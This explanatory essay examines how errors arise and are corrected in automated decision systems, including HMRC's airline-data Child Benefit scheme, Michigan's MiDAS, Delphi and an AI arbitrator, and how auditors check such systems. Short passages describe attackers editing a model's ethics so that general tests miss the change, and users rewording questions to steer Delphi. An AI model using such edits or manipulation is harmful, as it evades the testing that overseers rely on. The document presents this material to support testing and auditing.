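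HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom, but most don't have to confirm anything until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family moves abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the country's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, describes how HMRC tried to find these families using airline passenger data from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

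The data record intended journeys, which is a known weakness because someone who cancels a trip can appear to have left the country. The Home Office advised HMRC to treat a match only as a reason for further enquiries.

In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office checked 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and flagged 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) tax records for signs that these people still worked in Britain. This check removed 527 of them (12%), and other checks removed 79. HMRC suspended the payments of the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the country.

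HMRC found 2,245 of them ineligible. It reported this as 61%, while the National Audit Office gives 54%. The two figures have different denominators:

2,245 / 3,656 = 61% of enquiries

2,245 / (3,656 + 527) = 54% of matches investigated

About 87% of the matches investigated led to enquiries, and 61% of those enquiries found fraud or error, which is roughly 54% of all the matches investigated. The 54% figure is a better measure of the travel data because it includes the people whom the employment check cleared. The 61% figure shows how often HMRC was right to open an enquiry. HMRC was pleased with it, since its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error in about 50% of cases, and thought it justified suspending payments immediately. But even in the pilot, HMRC had stopped the payments of 1,411 eligible claimants.

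HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. The experienced staff weren't available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the employment check too complicated for them and moved the check to the end of the enquiry. For flights to most European countries, it also sent the traveller a 14-page form with over 70 questions. Employees had agreed on both changes at a workshop, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. The Home Office's search now covered five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the expansion had begun.

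By the end of October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in every one before asking the claimant anything. Some parents had cancelled a flight, and others had flown out and come home by ferry or train. A family that flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove home across the border could appear never to have returned. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided to suspend payments. But the procedure was to suspend them as soon as an enquiry opened, so having staff decide can't have protected claimants much from a misleading match.

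HMRC had no direct measure of claimants' experience and learned of the problem largely from claimants. It expected more telephone calls as it opened more enquiries, but calls rose faster than the number of active enquiries, from 4% of that number in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole didn't increase, so they would not have revealed the problem on their own. From mid-October, members of parliament and journalists also drew attention to it. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* recounts how articles in the Guardian and on a Northern Irish news site exposed the use of airline bookings that people had never taken up.

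HMRC knew by the middle of October that it had to act, but in the week of 20 October it still opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week. It did not stop opening new ones until the end of the month.

HMRC made the other repairs within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. It ran a simplified employment check on the open enquiries and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It let claimants confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents, and gave them four more weeks to respond. It also apologised and backdated the restored payments. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the enquiries into people it eventually found eligible. Roughly 1,000 eligible claimants were still waiting, about two months or more after their payments stopped. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long the average claimant had waited.

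The missing employment check explains only part of the harm. If HMRC had run it first, it would probably have protected most of the 5,327 people whom the later check identified. But another 8,829 eligible claimants would still have lost their payments for a time, because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries.

Asking claimants before stopping their payments would have cost little. At 2026–27 rates, paying an extra month of benefit to each of the 9,010 claimants found ineligible by April would have cost about £1.1 million if they all had one child, or £1.8 million if they all had two. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million.

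Despite its criticisms, the National Audit Office called the use of travel data innovative, found that the pilot had shown it to be effective, and credited HMRC with ordering an internal audit quickly. It also said HMRC should not be deterred from trying new methods against fraud and error, which cost £270 million a year in Child Benefit alone. The £60 million was less than half of the £128 million HMRC had first assumed for the year. HMRC had projected savings of £366 million over five years, a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 the government usually expects. HMRC's chief executive told parliament in a September 2026 letter that the savings would probably be lower than estimated (Marks, 2026).

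### A count of errors that kept changing

Official figures for the same 23,794 enquiries changed several times:

| Date the figures describe | Eligible | Ineligible | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 (71%) | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| End of December 2025, as later corrected | 12,800 (54%) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| April 2026, from the National Audit Office | 14,156 (59%) | 9,010 | 628 |
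| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 (61%) | 9,300 | 100 |

The initial figures come from Marks's evidence to parliament in January 2026, as reported by the trade site PublicTechnology. The corrected and July figures come from his letter in September.

Eligible people tended to answer quickly. HMRC assumed that people who never answered had left the country, and it closed their cases later. The number found ineligible therefore rose from about 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February. An auditor who had looked only at closed cases in December would have concluded that HMRC was wrong about more than 90% of claimants.

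Slow cases can't explain the fall from 71% to 59%, though, because both are shares of all the enquiries, and closing more of them could only have raised the number of eligible claimants. The 71% was a recording error. HMRC had included cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a letter Marks wrote in March, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

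The figures for Northern Ireland were wrong in the other direction. In January a minister said there had been 346 enquiries there, according to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026). The corrected number is 826, and 744 of those claimants (90%) were eligible. A senior HMRC official told parliament that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. But 140 cases are plenty to reveal an error rate anywhere near 90% if someone counts them separately.

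Even the latest figures depend on how HMRC treated doubtful cases. The telephone confirmations and the simplified employment check both favoured the claimant, so some of the 14,400 may not have been eligible, but some people who never replied may not have received the letter. After claimants asked HMRC to reconsider, the number found ineligible fell from 9,600 to 9,300. The National Audit Office's press statement *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a figure of "over 8000" wrongly suspended claimants, which appears to leave out the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after the employment check. An office that publishes an error count should therefore give its date and denominator, and say how it counted people who didn't answer.

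### Re-examining everyone in Michigan

HMRC already had a list of everyone whose payments it had suspended, but Michigan had to go back through two years of closed cases. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud and set penalties, often with no human decision. The agency ended the automatic findings in August 2015 and later made that change part of a legal agreement, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

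It then reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed against, 62,784 in all, which concerned 49,910 people. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency had originally found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

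The difference suggests that investigators stopped some false accusations, but it doesn't reliably measure their effect, because the agency may have referred different kinds of cases to them. Either way, 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud accusations that someone had supposedly examined.

In total, the agency reversed 43,928 findings, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases from the same period. Even if claimants had won all of those appeals, the review would have corrected almost nine times as many false findings.

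As in Britain, the early figures were misleading. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported that 93% of a first batch of 22,427 cases had been reversed.

One common cause was spreading earnings evenly over a period, the error behind Australia's Robodebt. In an interim count, the agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the reversed cases with staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The final review gives a different main reason for the reversals, that most of the people had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. Some of them may still have owed the overpayment, so reviewers had to decide separately whether the agency had overpaid someone and whether that person had meant to deceive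 it.

### Redress

Restoring a payment doesn't undo what happened while it was missing. Ruth may have paid overdraft fees or lost her flat, and other agencies may keep an accusation of fraud on file until someone tells them it was false.

HMRC offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, about one in 280 of those eligible, at an average of £63 each. When auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation. But a scheme that requires people to come forward with proof will miss many who were harmed, just as appeals do. HMRC could instead have used its own records to pay everyone a small fixed sum and kept individual claims for larger losses. Paying £20 to each of the 14,156 eligible claimants would have cost about £283,000, or 0.5% of the estimated savings.

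Michigan refunded $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed. To get further compensation, claimants had to bring a class action, which they began in 2015. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to Legal News. Two people with the same false finding could therefore have different rights if the agency had first taken money from one of them a week earlier. In January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended, a court approved a $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people shared it, according to the claimants' lawyers (Pitt Law, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*).

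### How a repair can break correct decisions

A corrected rule may depend on information that the old one didn't need. Suppose the office changes its program to count the time to reply from the day a letter arrives. Some claimants' arrival dates are blank, and the program treats a blank as zero and closes their cases at once. A claimant who replied after three days was safe under the old rule but now loses money.

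A rule can also become too lenient. When HMRC restarted its scheme, it at first excluded everyone in Northern Ireland. That protected people who travel through Dublin, but HMRC also missed ineligible claimants who had flown elsewhere. It found that claimants travelling to other destinations were ineligible about as often as those in the rest of the country, and included them again from April 2026.

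If a program learns its rule from cases, the office can repair the rule by adding the case the program got wrong. GenEth's repair of the lane clause was so narrow that it left nearby errors in place, but a repair can also change too many decisions. Suppose the office adds a case in which a parent missed a third appointment because a child was in hospital, with the verdict "excuse". A program that has no feature for illness may fit this case by excusing third absences for all parents. It will still decide every stored case correctly, so the new errors will appear only in cases that aren't stored.

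If a language model follows written principles, someone can add a sentence such as "Give great weight to documented medical emergencies." This would help a parent with a hospital letter. But the model might start to treat undocumented emergencies as unimportant and penalise a parent whom it used to excuse based on a telephone call. The new sentence may also conflict with an older one about treating similar absences alike.

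Retraining a model, or editing its internal values directly, is the hardest repair to predict, because nobody can see everything that has changed. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) contains more than 1,200 test edits of moral judgments. One edit changes a model's description of cheating in an exam from a sign of "dishonesty" to a sign of "creativity". The edits replace ordinary judgments with strange ones because those are harder to instil. Each edit comes with reworded prompts, which test whether the change carries over to other phrasings, and neighbouring prompts, which test whether it has spread to judgments that should have stayed the same. The models in the experiments, GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7b, are very old, but an office could use the same design. After teaching a model to excuse a parent whose child is in hospital, the office would test the same case in other words, and then a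 parent whose child has a dental check-up.

General tests of ability are a poor substitute for such neighbouring cases. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) edited the ethical behaviour of AI agents and found minimal disruption to their general knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that developers can repair one judgment with little effect on a model's other abilities. However, testers could miss a harmful change to a model's ethics if they tested only its knowledge and reasoning, and the paper warns that attackers could exploit this.

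Testing neighbouring cases reveals only the side effects that someone thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for others. The tool gives the same prompts, grouped by topic, to a model before and after a change. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two versions differ. Another model then uses that description to judge which version wrote each of a set of new answers, and the tool keeps the description only if it helps. In a test, the researchers instructed one version of a model to adopt a personality, and the tool detected it in every run.

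They also applied it to a model whose factual knowledge had been edited. The tool confirmed differences in about 41 of 135 groups of prompts about behaviour and personality, and in about 37 of 50 groups designed to draw out stereotypes. Most were subtle. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, descriptions of the differences distinguished the two versions with average scores of 0.63 and 0.71. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, so someone still has to decide whether each one matters. But an office that edits its model to correct one legal fact shouldn't assume that nothing else has changed.

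### Rerunning old cases

If the office has kept its old inputs, it can run both the original and repaired versions on them. Suppose it does this for 10,000 decisions on whether to penalise or excuse someone, and the original version got 300 wrong. The repaired version corrects 150 of these but makes 50 new mistakes, which leaves 200 errors. Accuracy rises from 97% to 98%, but these figures don't show that the repaired version would wrongly treat 50 people whom the original treated correctly.

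The office can find those 50 by having experts read only the 200 files on which the versions differ, preferably without knowing which version gave which answer. When there are only two possible answers and one of them is right, every changed decision is either a correction or a new mistake. The other 9,800 files contain the 150 errors that both versions make, and the office can estimate that number from a random sample of those files.

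If the system is a language model, some of the 200 changes may be due to chance, so the office should also run the original version twice and compare the two sets of answers.

When a repaired program is rerun on old files, they should include many that had nothing to do with the repair. Designers nearly always make a repair work on the cases that prompted it, so success on those is weak evidence that it works on others. Rerunning the files also can't correct false inputs. If HMRC had run a better program on the same airline data, the cancelled flights would still have looked like departures.

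### Restarting on a small scale

HMRC restarted its scheme in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. Claimants now had a month to reply before HMRC suspended anything, and another month before it made a final decision. Staff checked employment records first, and the travel data included ferries and trains. HMRC also cut the evidence it required from four items to two. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff contacted claimants to ask whether they had understood the forms.

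HMRC increased the number to 100 a week in the second half of April and expanded further over the summer. Marks reports that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650. Almost half of those closed concerned ineligible claimants, which is better than the 39% in the first rollout, but a sixth of the cases is too few to draw conclusions from yet. HMRC also plans safeguards against investigating the same person again over the same absence.

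A small restart limits the harm from a fault but is slow to reveal rare ones. As with an audit sample, ruling out an error rate above about 1% requires roughly 300 cases without an error, which takes six weeks at 50 cases a week.

Starting small also achieves little if nobody examines the results. HMRC's first rollout had begun slowly too, with about 2,000 enquiries in the seven weeks before it sped up in mid-September. If 59% of those claimants were eligible, as in the whole rollout, HMRC had by then stopped payments to nearly 1,200 eligible people.

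## Judging a proposed design by the checks it contains

People often have to judge an automated ethical decision system that they can't run, from a research paper, a tender or a product page. They can still look for the checks that would expose its errors, by asking seven questions:

1. What standard defines an error? "The system behaves ethically" is too vague, because no result could contradict it. "The system counts fourteen days from receipt" is specific enough to test.
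2. Who set that standard? A good answer names the people, explains how the designers chose them and describes what happened when they disagreed.
3. What did the designers test on unseen cases, meaning cases they had not used to build the system?
4. What does someone or something check during use, before a decision takes effect?
5. What does the system record? A reviewer needs to know which facts it had and which version of it decided.
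6. Who can contest a decision, and can the person who hears the challenge accept new evidence and change the result?
7. How does a confirmed error change the system, and what happens to people it has already affected?

Adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake, because one missing check can make the others ineffective. If Ruth's benefits office won't consider new evidence, even excellent records will only preserve the adviser's false entry.

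### What surveys of machine ethics found

The 2020 survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues is a useful baseline because it predates today's language models. Over half of the designs it covers, including the ethical governor for weapons, had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked examples or a remark that the results looked reasonable. Among the rest, about half used a test and half used a formal proof. Only six designs, including GenEth, were compared with experts' judgments.

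Fewer than 17% of the programs let users give feedback, and about 35% explained their output. Only 27% processed their input automatically. For the others, a person had to prepare at least part of each case by hand, so a demonstration couldn't show whether the program would have found the relevant facts itself.

The field also had no benchmarks, which are shared sets of test cases for comparing systems. Researchers had not agreed on the tasks or the right outputs, so readers could not tell which of two programs made fewer errors.

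Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that designers often counted a program as a success if it resolved a famous dilemma, such as the trolley problem, in a particular way. This is weak evidence, since a program that chose at random between two options would pass half the time. Like other written scenarios, a trolley problem also supplies all the facts, so it can't reveal a false record.

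Nallur is sympathetic to the habit of judging designs by the checks they contain, because proper experiments are slow and expensive. In one experiment, researchers gave a robot Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's survival. The robot predicted the results of its actions and gave each violation of the laws a negative value. Nallur warns that a typing error in those values could reverse the robot's priorities, so researchers would have to repeat even a careful experiment after each change to the code.

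Five years later, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) found in their survey, *Computational Machine Ethics*, that most programs that learn from examples had been evaluated, but nearly 50% of the papers on "top-down" designs, which start from written principles, had no evaluation. They didn't count a guided walk through an example as an evaluation.

That figure doesn't show whether top-down designs have improved. By Tolmeijer and colleagues' classification, about half of the top-down designs also had an informal evaluation or none. But the two surveys define evaluation differently and cover many of the same papers, so their similar figures partly reflect the same old programs.

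The change in benchmarks is clearer. Zhong and colleagues describe several, including ETHICS, a collection of everyday scenarios that deliberately leaves out ambiguous cases. Others put a program in a simulated environment, such as an electricity network whose users must share energy fairly. MoReBench has since added harder dilemmas. However, Zhong and colleagues still found no standard measure of success, and many of the new tools had few users.

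Neither survey covers much of what happens after a decision. The 2025 survey sorts designs by where their ethical guidance comes from, how they decide and how they are evaluated. It has no category for records, appeals or repairs, so a design could do well in all three categories even if Ruth had nobody to call about a wrong decision.

### When the prototype defence stops working

Many of these papers were not meant to describe a finished product. A paper that shows how to express Kant's ethics in logic can be valuable even if nobody runs the program, just as a new proof technique can be before anyone applies it. Tolmeijer and colleagues accept that an informal evaluation may be enough when researchers are mainly building theory. They also point out that evaluation is hard when experts disagree about the right answers.

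The first defence fails once someone relies on the program's output to decide how to treat a real person. It fails even before then if a paper claims that a program behaves ethically, and not just that someone could build it, because a claim about behaviour needs results to support it.

Even when people disagree about the right answer, a designer can check whether a program contradicts itself or miscounts a deadline. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that laypeople and experts largely agree about ordinary situations, and they think the lack of agreed answers matters little in practice if designers confine their machines to such situations. A supplier that says its software handles only routine cases therefore can't justify leaving out checks by claiming that nobody knows the right answers.

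Even an early prototype can meet some of the seven demands with little effort. Its designers can name the standard, set aside a few cases before they start, and publish the code, which Tolmeijer and colleagues found researchers rarely did. An appeals procedure can wait until there are decisions to appeal.

### Delphi

Delphi shows how quickly that defence can stop applying to a research prototype. Jiang and colleagues released it in 2021 with their paper *Can Machines Learn Morality?* and let the public question it online. It was a language model that answered moral questions about everyday situations, such as whether someone may ignore a friend's phone call. It was trained on what the Delphi team called a moral textbook for machines, which Zhong and colleagues describe as a large collection of judgments compiled from existing datasets.

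The standard was agreement with the judgments of ordinary people, mostly crowd workers in the United States, so their shared prejudices would count as correct.

Delphi was tested better than most earlier designs. Its developers measured it on separate test questions, including ETHICS, and compared it with GPT-3, an earlier language model. They also compared its verdicts with those of crowd workers, and its accuracy was high. But members of the public soon got offensive, illogical and inconsistent answers from it, and found they could sometimes get the answer they wanted by rewording the question. The likely reason is that test questions resemble the training questions when both come from the same kinds of source, whereas people trying to break a system ask stranger questions.

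The main outside examination of Delphi came from Talat and colleagues, whose criticisms Zhong and colleagues summarise. Talat's group doubted that the training situations were representative and objected to using a description of what people think as a guide to what they ought to do. In their view, moral questions are not tests to be passed, and automating the answers discourages debate. These criticisms concern the project's design more than its error rate, so they would still apply if Delphi matched the crowd's judgments perfectly.

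Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype for studying the promise and limits of teaching morality to machines, and that nobody should use it for advice. They also argued that AI systems need some understanding of human norms because people already use them widely. Both points are reasonable, but the second is a better argument for research on moral judgment than for answering strangers' questions. A disclaimer also does little to fix the wording of the answers. "It's wrong" reads as a verdict, and Delphi could instead have said "most of the people we asked would call this wrong," which describes what the model had learned.

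Delphi does worse on the remaining questions. It gave a short verdict without reasons, so a user who disagreed had no premise to dispute. It made no official decisions, so it didn't need a formal appeal process, but the lack of reasons supports Talat and colleagues' worry about debate. After the launch, the team made Delphi more resistant to racist and sexist statements, which corrected a known kind of error, and users had found many of the examples. But the crowd's judgments were still the standard, so this correction couldn't answer the objection to using them as a guide.

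### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in autumn 2025. According to its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the system handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it, and partly for that reason it had not produced an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). In May 2026, the law firm Dechert expected it to expand to other kinds of dispute later in the year (*Arbitration*, 2026).

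The software first summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. A human arbitrator then edits the software's list of the main issues and comments on its analysis of them. Finally, the software drafts an award. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) let the arbitrator approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

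The parties' corrections are a valuable check while the system is in use. If Ruth's benefits office also let people correct the summary, she would see "did not attend" in it and could object before anyone stopped her payment. But the parties never see the software's analysis of the issues or its draft, so they can't catch a misread contract clause at that stage.

The standard for a correct award is not entirely clear. An award should follow the contract and the law, but LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reports that the software was trained on more than 1,500 of the association's past construction awards. Arbitrators also guided its development, so it may repeat their habitual mistakes.

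The association tested the software on more than 1,000 simulated cases, with arbitrators, lawyers and law students playing the parts. The cases were based on completed disputes, so the association could compare the software's results with the original awards. Neither LawNext's report nor the product page gives an error rate. For an error rate to be useful, readers would need to know whether the test disputes were also used for training, since overlap between the two sets was the weakness of GenEth's evaluation.

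The figures the American Arbitration Association does publish concern speed and cost. Its product page reports early results of cases finishing 20–25% faster, with savings of at least 35%. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025) gives the same numbers and attributes them to "early testing". The figures therefore predate the service and can't come from finished cases.

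That document also makes the human arbitrator responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies in the AI's work. This is a heavy burden for one person reading a finished draft. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback, and arbitrators in the tests reported getting through the case materials 30–50% faster than usual. Automation bias is an obvious risk. Working through the issues before the draft arrives may reduce it, but the rules don't require arbitrators to record their own view of the outcome first.

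The association could measure much of this from its own files. It could publish how often arbitrators change the winner or the sum in the software's draft. A low rate, such as 2%, might mean that the drafts are excellent or that the arbitrators trust them too much. To help tell which, the association could give arbitrators some closed disputes with errors deliberately added to the drafts.

A losing party has far fewer ways to find and correct an error. It can pay for copies of case documents held on the platform, unless the association considers them privileged or confidential, but it can't make the arbitrator testify. It has ten business days to ask for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator can't reconsider the merits, even if the award rests on a misreading of the contract.

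Courts add little further checking of arbitration decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes the law professor David Horton, who doubts that even an invented legal citation would be enough by itself to overturn an award. In an earlier dispute, a man accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case against the games company Valve. A federal court dismissed his petition for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the ChatGPT claim.

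Awards written entirely by people are just as final. Construction firms that choose this process accept that finality in return for a quick result, and they can agree at the start to make the award advisory. Ruth never chose her benefits office's software, so she needs a stronger right to challenge it. Bloomberg Government reports that the association expects to eventually use the tool in consumer and employment disputes. Consent means less there, because many people accept arbitration clauses in contracts they can't negotiate.

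LawNext reports that arbitrators' edits feed back into the software, which should help correct the errors they notice. But when they miss an error, the software may count the lack of an edit as approval. If someone finds the error a year later, the rules provide no way to reopen the awards it affected.

Software updates make that search harder. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* points out that different models, and different versions of one model, reach systematically different outcomes. Under the association's rules, the version of the rules in force on the filing date governs a case, but there is no equivalent provision for the software version.

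Other providers are adopting similar designs. In August 2026, ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian company, announced an AI arbitrator for small disputes, with a person who confirms that the reasoning is sound before releasing the award. The announcement describes how the company taught the software to write fair decisions and avoid inventing things, but gives no test results.

### What outside auditors need

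A reader who can't get these answers from a supplier may have to depend on an auditor. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, describe ethics-based auditing as a structured process for comparing past or present behaviour with moral principles or norms. An audit can examine a system's reasoning, its code or its effects on people. Each kind of access lets an auditor find different errors:

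| What the auditor can use | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The running system, with invented cases | Contradictions and wrong deadlines | How often real decisions are wrong |
| A random sample of real decisions and their inputs | The rate of errors visible in the files | False records and missing facts |
| The rules, code, training data and past versions | The cause of an error and when it began | Whether officials follow the output |
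| Staff, complaints and appeal results | Whether anyone acts on a known error | Harm that nobody reported |

The public had only the first kind of access to Delphi, which was enough to expose contradictions. An auditor of the AI arbitrator would also need the drafts, the signed awards and the software version used in each case. Confidentiality makes this difficult, but the association could remove the parties' names or let the auditor work on its premises.

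Language models are more complicated to check because one model may serve thousands of organisations. In *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023), Mökander, Schuett and colleagues propose separate audits of the company that provides a model, the model itself and each application built on it. A clean audit of the model wouldn't reveal that Ruth's office had connected it to a notes field that nobody fills in.

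Deciding what to audit can be hard. Mökander and Floridi followed an ethics-based audit at the drug company AstraZeneca for a year and found that the main difficulties included setting the audit's scope and measuring its results. An office that audited only what it called "AI" might leave out the simple program that miscounts Ruth's deadline.

Even with complete access, an auditor can't settle some questions. If the office's principles require it both to respect claimants' circumstances and to treat everyone alike, an auditor can show that the software favours one principle over the other, but not whether it should. An audit also covers only the version the auditor saw. The supplier may change the software the following week, or may have prepared a special version for the audit, so auditors should be able to return without notice.

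An auditor needs independence as well as access. A supplier that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next time, and it may publish only a favourable summary. A public body could reduce both problems by appointing the auditor itself and requiring publication of the full findings, apart from personal data.

Outsiders may be able to do some testing without a supplier's cooperation. The American Arbitration Association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI arbitrator's reasoning to predict an outcome from one party's documents. A researcher with access could run consistency checks on it, for example by changing only the companies' names. Any contradictions would be weaker evidence about real awards, because in real cases the other party can reply and a human arbitrator can rewrite the draft.
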